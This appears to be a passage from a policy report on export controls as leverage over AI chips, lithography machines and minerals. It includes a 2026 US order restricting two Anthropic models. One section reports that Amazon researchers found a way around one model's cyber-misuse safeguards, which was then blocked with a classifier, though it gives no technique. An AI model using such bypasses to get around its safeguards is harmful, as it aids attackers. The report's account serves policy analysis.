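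It may be hard to make Chinese companies keep such a promise. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026), from the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls the requirements sound but doubts that BIS could detect a breach, since someone would have to notice model weights moving across a Chinese network. The threat of no further sales is also weak if a buyer can get hundreds of thousands of chips in one order, since it may not need more. In the bargaining model, q, the chance of detection, is low from the start, and L, the loss from a cut-off, falls sharply once the chips are delivered. A safety condition on the same sale would have the same weaknesses. Smaller orders spread over time would help enforce both the promise and the safety condition.

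IAPS estimated that the rule allowed China up to 900,000 H200s, about two years of Chinese production at the time. The 25% charge would raise at most $6.75 billion, which implies a price of $30,000 a chip. The government collects the charge as an import tariff, because chips made in Taiwan must pass through an American laboratory on their way to China. IAPS thought courts might reject this arrangement, but Nvidia and AMD have little reason to sue because they gain from the sales. The charge also gives the government a financial interest in approving licences, including for buyers with weak assurances.

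### Investment as a general condition

In early 2026 Commerce considered extending the Gulf approach to most of the world. Press reports in March described a draft rule that would have required American approval for nearly all exports of advanced AI chips. Orders of up to 1,000 GB300s would have gone through a light review. A company that wanted more than 200,000 in one country would have needed its government to make security promises and invest in American AI. Even close allies, which the Diffusion Rule had exempted, would have had to bargain for the chips for their largest data centres. Commerce withdrew the draft within weeks.

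Two other projects offer benefits without setting many terms. Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Groups of American companies propose packages of chips, models and applications for foreign buyers, and the government supports the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. Each package must include measures to secure its AI models against attack, but the order doesn't require sellers to show that the models are safe to use. This is mostly diffusion in Winter-Levy's sense. A safety condition would be easier to add to this programme than to a licence, because buyers would receive models that had already been tested and nobody would have to inspect them abroad.

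Pax Silica is a group of states that the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Israel and Singapore were among the first to sign its declaration, and Qatar, the UAE and India followed early in 2026. Members say they will protect sensitive technology from countries of concern and coordinate investment. The declaration is not binding, and it doesn't promise chips in return for any particular conduct. Membership did not stop BIS from putting Singapore on a list of countries that need licences in November 2026.

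### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia chips could still rent access to them in another country. BIS advised in January 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Renting became one of the easiest ways around the chip controls, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* notes. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS clear power over remote access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026).

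The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted under its existing powers on 19 November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) regulates the chips in the data centre rather than treating their rental as an export. A company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to firms based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or to firms whose ultimate parent is based there. The rule defines "significant" as more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP).

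To get a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The limit is therefore about 760 H100s, or around 300 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which are rated at about 40,000 each. A data centre with 760 H100s needs roughly 1 megawatt of power. If its chips ran at a third of their top speed, the data centre would take about 13 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for a model of concern. So the limit is far below what a company needs to train a leading model, and it also applies to many data centres that only run models for users.

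An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's work between connected sites, because BIS adds up the computing power of data centres networked to work as a unified whole, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also covers a centre that starts serving Chinese firms years after it bought its chips, even if the operator was not part of the original sale. A centre that served such customers before the rule has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or it risks losing access to future chips. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

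BIS will decide applications case by case, so the rule is not an outright ban, but BIS does not explain in its summary what a Chinese developer could do to qualify. BIS says it wants to prevent Chinese firms from using American chips to train advanced models, because such models could support weapons programmes, cyberattacks and disinformation. Safety researchers worry about some of the same dangers, but the controls depend on where the customer's parent company is based. There is no mention in BIS's summary or the two law firms' accounts of any duty to test models, build safeguards into them or report incidents.

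The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will pass them on. The Commerce Secretary can add countries. Companies with American parents are exempt if sellers meet reporting requirements. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these as monthly. Microsoft can therefore get chips for a Malaysian data centre more easily than a Malaysian competitor can, a commercial advantage that officials may or may not have intended.

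BIS also threatened governments. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, tighter licensing or a lower status in the American export system. This security condition applies to a state's own enforcement, much as the aviation ratings apply to a national regulator. But BIS has not published anything like the checklist of what Mexico had to do to regain its rating.

The same rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. The United States was still interested in controlling models, since it had restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models by a separate order in June.

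Early commercial effects seem large. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). It expects Chinese laboratories to train more models at home and keep running them abroad. That is plausible, because training a large model needs many connected chips, while a model can answer users' questions from many small, separate data centres. SemiAnalysis also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have already reached China, so the rule cannot cut Chinese developers off from American chips altogether.

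### Deals and policy

Trump officials defend selling chips to China as a way to keep the world on American technology. Lutnick argued in July 2025 that the United States should sell China its fourth-best chips so that Chinese developers would come to depend on them and Huawei would lose customers. BIS gave a similar reason for the H200 terms, which it said would protect the benefits of American leadership in AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) ties the remote-access rule to both the global spread of American products and protection against adversaries. (The administration has officially replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".) The Biden administration's announcement of the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory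 Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), also combined the two aims. The two administrations disagreed mainly about how much to restrict friendly countries and whether to charge for access.

The officials' argument is partly convincing. The Diffusion Rule gave Israel and Poland a reason to resent Washington and look for other suppliers, and a ban gives a buyer more reason to replace the input. The argument is weaker for China, whose government discouraged purchases of the H20 and at first held up the H200. Beijing evidently wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and American sales are unlikely to change that.

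Critics object that the administration has replaced rules with bargains. Liza Tobin, who had worked on China at the National Security Council under Trump and Biden, asked after the 15% deal whether Lockheed Martin would next sell China F-35 fighters for a commission. The Carnegie Endowment had warned in May 2025 that Washington lacked the staff to negotiate dozens of agreements and judge thousands of licences. It expected either a backlog or deals that gave away valuable technology for little in return. Its examples of what Washington might demand included lower tariffs, more military spending, less Chinese investment and looser regulation of American technology companies, but not safety tests. Trump made the demand for looser regulation explicit that August, when he threatened to restrict chip exports to countries with digital taxes and regulations.

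The United States has also loosened export controls in return for trade concessions. In November 2025, as part of a trade deal with China, it suspended for one year a rule that had extended Entity List restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, according to Husch Blackwell's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China* (2025). If the United States is willing to negotiate over its security rules, it would probably negotiate over safety conditions too.

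The November 2026 rule addresses part of the criticism, since it is published, sets a numerical limit and allows a period for public comment. But BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this had never happened before with a BIS rule. The rule also leaves the Commerce Secretary wide discretion, as Wang (2026) noted in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* when the rule came out, shortly before a meeting between Trump and President Xi Jinping. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) had already advised companies planning data centres abroad that political trends mattered even more than which controls applied.

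Between January 2025 and November 2026, a data-centre company in Malaysia faced a quota that was later dropped, then a possible demand that its government invest in the United States, and finally a licence requirement from which its American competitors were exempt. Such unpredictability makes a poor basis for safety conditions, because buyers will meet them only if they expect the terms to last.

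## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models

In June 2026 the United States used export controls to get an AI model's safeguards changed, but the company was American. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The department withdrew the requirement 18 days later, after Anthropic had added a safeguard and government researchers had tested it.

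### From release to shutdown

Anthropic had released the models on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters to block requests likely to help a hacker. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations that find and fix weaknesses in software. The government had tested Fable before its release and approved it, according to a person close to the company cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

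Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Amazon alerted the administration. Accounts of what happened next conflict. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company got 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing before then about a national security threat. But Fortune also cites reports of several earlier calls in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued to officials that the bypass was narrow. Anthropic therefore knew about the complaint, though perhaps not that an order was coming.

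Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it must apply for a licence before providing Mythos or Fable to any destination abroad or to any foreign person "wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and explained how to apply, but gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

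Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans the order did not cover. Amodei phoned Lutnick that night to tell him the order meant taking the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

### A private letter with the force of a rule

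BIS normally publishes its licence requirements, but it can also send an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for particular transactions. The requirement applies at once, with no public notice or comment. BIS had used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before a broader public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), but none had covered every foreigner in the world.

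Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The departments that review ordinary licence applications do not have to sign off on an "is informed" letter. Kessler denied that a phone call from Amazon had prompted the order. He said it came from the government's own assessment of the risk, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. However, CAISI was only peripherally involved in the decision, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which attributes the order to a struggle for influence among people close to the president.

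Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal powers the letter cited. The first, which Commerce had never used before, lets the department place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

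Neither power fits the order well. The military-intelligence rule covers a defined list of countries, but the letter applied equally to a Canadian engineer in California and a Chinese intelligence officer. Export law also concerns the transfer of technology, and Fable's users never receive the model; they send it questions over the internet and get answers back. The Diffusion Rule's control on models had covered only their weights, and BIS's old advice that remote use was not an export still stood.

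Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's possible reply that access amounts to a transfer because a rival can train its own model on a very large number of Fable's answers. But export rules already let companies give foreigners in the United States a program's compiled code, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests instead that some answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed for cyberattacks. That would justify blocking those answers, but the letter blocked the whole model. A customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, and the government withdrew the order a week later, before any court had decided whether it was lawful.

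### How Anthropic got the order lifted

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where they met officials almost every day. According to the official who spoke to Axios, the company at first wanted to show that it had already solved the problem. CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, said Anthropic's changes were not good enough, and the company made more. Lutnick then lifted the order in two steps.

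| Letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 June | Licence needed for any foreign person | Licence needed for any foreign person | In force until further notice |
| 26 June | No licence needed for listed organisations, their foreign staff or Anthropic's | Licence still needed | Lutnick can change the list at any time |
| 30 June | No licence needed | No licence needed | Three commitments, with a right to bring the requirement back |

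The 26 June list contained more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Both models became available again on 1 July, but organisations still needed government approval to use Mythos.

The new safeguard is a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask and what the model produces. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), in more than 99% of cases it blocks the technique that Amazon reported. CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extremely strong. The classifier also stops a larger number of harmless coding requests, which go to an older model instead.

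The order probably improved safety only slightly. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including rivals' products, could do what Fable had done in Amazon's report, so an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. Anthropic stood to benefit from this finding, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from firms such as Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting its position.

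The commitments for later models may matter more. In the 30 June letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic's announcement was more specific. It promised to give the government early access to any model that substantially advances capabilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It also promised to quickly share new ways around its safeguards, to set aside computing power for government testing, and to help write a voluntary industry-wide standard.

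Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Anthropic's access to foreign customers therefore depends, in writing, on how it safeguards its models, a condition that no published chip deal has included. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the American law firm Spencer Fane, notes that the government has not disclosed the exact terms. The letter doesn't define a breach or give Anthropic any right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. If officials can decide afterwards what the condition meant, a company will have trouble knowing how much testing is enough.

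### OpenAI's delayed release

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also reached the public later than the company wanted, but without a letter from Commerce. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to give the model first to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI began with about 20 partners. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reported. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July.

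The officials had no legal power to require this and did not claim any. A White House official quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) said that companies alone decide when to release their models. The official pointed to an executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June, ten days before the Anthropic letter. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before other trusted partners receive it, and states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing of new models. Agencies had not finished designing the scheme when GPT-5.6 was ready.

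OpenAI also called its limited release voluntary, though it said the arrangement should not become the long-term default. But it agreed to the limits within two weeks of Anthropic's models going offline. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route. In the bargaining model, carrying out one threat raised p for the next. OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials before 12 June, so the order was not the only influence.

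### Safety, security or pressure

The talks suggest that Washington withheld access until safety improved. According to Fortune (2026), US officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it addressed their security concerns. They rejected its first changes and accepted later ones. Anthropic had thought the original safeguards adequate, so it would probably not have added the classifier so soon without the order. If Lutnick did want the models offline for everyone, he seems to have used a rule about foreigners to get a general recall that export law does not provide for.

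But the first letter did not state a safety condition. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to lift the order and whether he had judged other developers' models by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A condition published with the order would have answered both questions.

In his letters, Lutnick instead described the order as a security measure against foreign military users. He justified it by the risk of diversion to military intelligence, and cited BIS's evaluation of the same risk when he withdrew it. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The 26 June letter fits this explanation well, because it restored the less protected model first, to organisations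 that the government had approved. Anthropic said that the White House had never raised Chinese access with it, and that it already barred use from inside China. Lutnick's wording is weak evidence of his motive, because export law lets BIS act on security grounds, and an official worried mainly about a faulty safeguard would have had to write much the same letter.

Some observers saw the order as punishment. Anthropic had refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans at the time to control other models with similar abilities. In August a federal judge struck down the supply-chain label as a violation of Anthropic's constitutional rights, while Anthropic continued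 to fight a second one. By September, according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), Lutnick was saying that Anthropic had "done what we asked" and was back on the right side.

However, the complaint came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered, and officials also held back GPT-5.6 from OpenAI, which had no such feud with the Pentagon. The demand for better safeguards best explains how the order ended. The feud may help explain why Anthropic got 90 minutes and a threat of prosecution while OpenAI got a request, but the difference may also be because Fable was already in public use and GPT-5.6 was not.

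Anthropic did not object to the government having this sort of power. Days before the order, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, as long as the law protected companies from favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

### Why it worked on Anthropic

Commerce had advantages over Anthropic that it would not have over a foreign company buying chips. The order withheld a finished model from customers, so Anthropic lost a market rather than an input, as Mexican airlines did when the American regulator downgraded Mexico. Anthropic couldn't respond by finding another supplier or other customers, because the order covered the whole world. Anthropic had also just filed confidentially to go public, and investors valued it at more than $900 billion, so a long shutdown would have been very expensive.

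Anthropic was also within reach of American prosecutors, so the threat was easy to believe. The fix was fairly easy to check because the government could examine the models with help from the people who built them. Neither would be true of a data-centre company in Malaysia that promised to test whatever it trained on American chips.

### Allies had no terms to meet

Foreign users bore much of the burden of the order and could do nothing to end it. Britain asked for an exemption, and Washington refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). NATO was among the organisations that lost access without notice, according to The Next Web (2026). Allied businesses and governments also had no contractual remedy, Woodward and Rogoyski note. No safety law or promise to guard the models would have restored their access, so the order simply blocked allies, even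 though Anthropic could negotiate an end to it.

A European Commission spokesperson said that such measures should not discriminate against partners, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that countries would not buy American models if Washington could switch them off overnight, and Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for broad access. The ifo Institute, a German economic research group, responded by calling for more European data centres, chip factories and power supply. According to the institute, Europe has less than 5% of the world's AI infrastructure, compared with 75% for the United States.

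Chinese models can reportedly already do most of what Fable 5 does, though not what Mythos 5 does, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The order gave allies a reason to try them. If a safety condition pushed users towards models with weaker safeguards, everyone could be worse off. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments without leading AI developers negotiate guaranteed access in advance.

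Access remained unequal after the order ended. On 2 July the administration was still keeping allies from the most powerful models, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not use. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reportedly did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

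## Lithography machines and minerals

The allies that lost access to Anthropic's models in June supply inputs that American AI companies need. The Netherlands makes the lithography machines, Japan many of the chemicals, South Korea most of the high-bandwidth memory and Taiwan the finished processors. China refines the rare earths and gallium. Since 2019, all of these countries except South Korea have restricted exports of chip inputs as leverage or as a security measure, but none did so to make AI safer.

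### What an EUV machine does

A lithography machine projects a shrunken image of a circuit onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Other tools then etch the pattern into the silicon, and the factory repeats the process for dozens of layers. The finest line that a single exposure can print is roughly

k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide an angle of light the optics collect, and k reflects how well the factory has tuned the process (about 0.3 in good production). ASML's best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light and have an NA of 1.35. Its EUV machines use 13.5-nanometre light, and most have an NA of 0.33.

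DUV: 0.3 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 43 nanometres

EUV: 0.3 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 12 nanometres

(Labels such as "5 nanometres" are names for manufacturing generations, and no part of such a chip has to be that small.)

The short wavelength of EUV light is very hard to produce and handle. Inside the machine, a laser hits droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second and turns them into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb that light, so the process runs in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Zeiss, a German optics company, polishes the mirrors to within a fraction of a nanometre. Another German company, Trumpf, makes the laser, and the light source comes from Cymer, a Californian company that ASML bought in 2013. A rival to ASML would have to match the skills of all these companies. Nikon, ASML's only competitor in the most advanced DUV machines, gave up developing EUV machines.

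A factory without EUV can print one fine layer in several DUV exposures, each slightly offset from the last. Every extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment, so the factory makes fewer chips and discards more of them. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has reached the 7-nanometre generation this way and reportedly the 5-nanometre one at low yields and high cost, as Esposito and Sergi (2026) write in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*. China is also funding EUV research. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips.

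### Dutch licences since 2019

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC. American officials then lobbied the Dutch to stop the sale. According to Reuters, when Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House in July 2019, officials there showed him an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. The licence had just run out, the government did not renew it, and ASML never shipped the machine. Ministers would not discuss the application, saying only that they weigh commercial interests against security.

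In October 2022 Washington stopped American companies from selling China the tools for advanced chip production and asked its allies to follow. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament in March 2023 that the Netherlands would require licences for the more advanced DUV machines as well. She said the aims were to keep Dutch goods out of foreign weapons, avoid long-term dependence on other countries, and preserve Dutch technological leadership. The June 2023 regulation did not name China and relied on an EU provision that lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights, according to CSIS. In September 2024 the Dutch extended the licence requirement to two older DUV models that Washington had already restricted under its own rules.

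Chinese factories bought what they could while it was still legal. According to Esposito and Sergi, Dutch sales of advanced lithography equipment to China doubled between 2022 and 2023 and doubled again the next year. ASML also kept servicing the machines it had already delivered.

The Netherlands blocks sales of EUV machines to China. The successful demand in this case was the one Washington made of the Dutch. They had approved an EUV sale before American officials intervened, which is good evidence that the pressure changed their decision. This fits Drezner's argument that governments concede more readily to friends. Washington also had legal leverage, because ASML's machines contain American parts.

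### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act) to tighten these controls by statute. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the original bill would have banned sales of immersion DUV machines to all of China, named five Chinese chip companies as restricted, and given allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If an ally did not, Washington would extend its foreign direct product rule, which applies US licensing to goods made abroad, to that ally's equipment.

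The sponsors gave security and commercial reasons for the bill. The opening findings of US Congress' *MATCH Act* (2026) describe AI as changing military affairs and the balance of power. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican sponsor, complained that American companies face stricter rules than their competitors in allied countries. Neither reason concerns how developers train or test AI models.

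The threat leaves the Dutch government little to bargain over. ASML loses the Chinese sales whether the government complies or refuses, because American licensing would block them anyway. By complying, the government would keep only formal control over its export policy, and it would be using that control as Washington wished. So the Dutch have concentrated on defeating the bill. Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk (IO+, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026). In November the government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). In early December the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress, arguing that the bill could undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

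Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, objected that allies should settle export restrictions through consultation. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, planned to be in Washington on 9 and 10 December to argue against the bill, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). A Democratic senator had suggested that the bill might be postponed until 2027.

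The annual defence bill text that a senior House Republican released on 8 December keeps the MATCH Act in a softened form. The House could vote on the bill within days, Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, told them that the softened version would still ban the use of US technology in several advanced tools that companies can now sell to China. The Senate must also pass the bill and the president must sign it.

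ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes the bill as Congress's first major attempt to write export controls into statute, which would make them much harder for an administration to change. A president could no longer trade the controls away for minerals or tariff cuts, but also could not offer China machines in return for safety commitments unless Congress included a waiver.

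### Why none of the four allies has asked for safety terms

CSIS lists the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as controlling key chokepoints in the supply chain for AI and chips. Germany's control is less direct, because companies such as Zeiss and Trumpf supply parts for ASML's machines and the Dutch government licenses the finished product. None of the other four appears to have proposed AI safety terms for its exports, although several have taken a public interest in AI safety. The Netherlands and South Korea held the first international summit on responsible military use of AI in The Hague in February 2023, where about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a joint call to action. Three weeks later Schreinemacher announced the new machine licences without linking them to the summit. South Korea hosted an AI safety summit in May 2024, and since January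 2026 its own law has required safety measures for the largest models, but it has not asked companies that buy its memory chips to take such measures.

One obstacle is the number of companies between ASML and an AI developer. ASML sells a machine to TSMC, which prints chips for Nvidia, which sells them to a cloud company, which rents them to a developer. A Dutch safety condition would have to pass through each of those contracts. The United States can control a chip's later sales through its foreign direct product rule, but no ally has an equivalent. The Netherlands could refuse TSMC its next machine, but that would punish TSMC for the conduct of another company's customer. South Korea is better placed because SK Hynix and Samsung sell memory directly to the companies that design AI processors, so a Korean condition would have to pass through fewer contracts.

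A European government that feared a model could help terrorists make a biological weapon might be able to demand safeguards under the EU provision that the Dutch used in 2023. The provision covers public security, which includes preventing terrorism, though no court has considered this argument. Japan has less legal room because it restricts individual foreign buyers only over weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses, which probably don't cover an untested commercial model. CSIS finds that most allies have similarly limited powers to control what an export is used for. The international control lists change too slowly to help.

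The four governments also have a lot to lose. South Korea and Taiwan rely on American military protection, and the Korean memory companies need Washington's permission to bring American tools into their Chinese factories. A demand that OpenAI or Google accept Korean safety inspectors would put those arrangements at risk. China can also retaliate. Its ambassador in The Hague warned the Dutch that China would not "just swallow" their alignment with American controls. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in the Netherlands, and China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory. Carmakers began to run short of parts, and the Dutch suspended their order in November.

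### Japan, South Korea and three chemicals

Japan has shown how an ally with a grievance can use its position in the chip industry. In July 2019 it began to require a separate licence, which could take up to 90 days, for each shipment to South Korea of photoresist (the light-sensitive coating on a wafer), hydrogen fluoride (which etches and cleans wafers) and a plastic film for displays. South Korea bought more than 90% of both its photoresist and the film from Japan, and about 44% of its hydrogen fluoride. In August Japan also removed South Korea from its list of trusted export destinations.

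Japan said it imposed the curbs because South Korea's export checks were weak and could let sensitive goods reach the wrong hands. But the previous autumn, South Korea's Supreme Court had ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans whom they had forced to work during the Second World War. Japan maintained that a 1965 treaty had settled such claims. Its trade minister mentioned the dispute when he explained the decision, but the government denied retaliating.

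Japan's written condition for lifting the curbs concerned security, but they ended after South Korea met a political one. In early 2020 South Korea tightened its export law and hired more staff for its export-control office, which addressed most of Japan's stated complaint, but Japan kept the curbs. In March 2023 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, announced that a Korean foundation would pay the victims instead of the Japanese companies. Ten days later Japan agreed to lift the curbs on the three materials, and South Korea dropped its complaint at the World Trade Organization.

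The curbs never stopped a Korean chip factory, because Japan kept granting licences, but they did make Korean companies look for alternatives. Imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell by more than 80% between 2018 and 2020 as Korean producers improved their own, so Japan hurt its own suppliers even though it only partly carried out its threat. South Korea still depended heavily on Japan for photoresist, which is harder to make.

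A government using AI safety as a cover for another dispute could do the same thing. Buyers would find out only after meeting the published terms, which is a reason to have an independent body judge compliance.

### Taiwan and South Africa

South Africa does not formally recognise Taiwan, but the two kept unofficial offices in each other's countries. In 2025 South Africa downgraded Taiwan's office to a commercial one and pressed it to leave Pretoria, the seat of government, for Johannesburg. On 23 September Taiwan announced that exporters would need approval to send 47 chip-related products to South Africa. It said South Africa's conduct threatened Taiwan's national security.

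South Africa asked for talks, and Taiwan suspended the chip restrictions two days later, before they had taken effect. South Africa's foreign ministry had pointed out that the country supplies metals chipmakers need, such as palladium. Taiwan got talks and showed that it was willing to use chips in a diplomatic dispute, but South Africa did not reverse its decision about the office. South Africa was probably too small a customer for the threat to hurt Taiwan much, and South Africa could have bought most ordinary chips elsewhere.

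### China's mineral controls

China has used minerals in a similar way on a much larger scale, usually as a response to someone else's restriction.

| Date | China's step | What came just before or with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | Three days earlier, the Dutch published their rule on DUV machines |
| December 2024 | Ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | One day earlier, BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and listed 140 more companies |
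| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | Two days earlier, President Trump announced sweeping tariffs |
| June and July 2025 | Faster licences for magnets | Washington lifted curbs on chip-design software and allowed H20 sales |
| October 2025 | Wider rare-earth rules, covering some goods made abroad | Ten days earlier, BIS extended its Entity List to affiliates of listed companies |
| November 2025 | Suspension of the October rules for a year | Washington suspended the affiliates rule for a year and cut tariffs |

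The April 2025 licences showed how strong this leverage could be. The seven elements they covered include dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets working at high temperatures. Exporters had to say who would use the material and for what, and the first approvals came slowly. Within weeks some carmakers were running out of magnets, and Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week in May. Washington responded by telling the three main suppliers of chip-design software to stop selling to China. After talks in London in June, China sped up the magnet licences and the United States lifted the software ban.

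### The October 2025 rules

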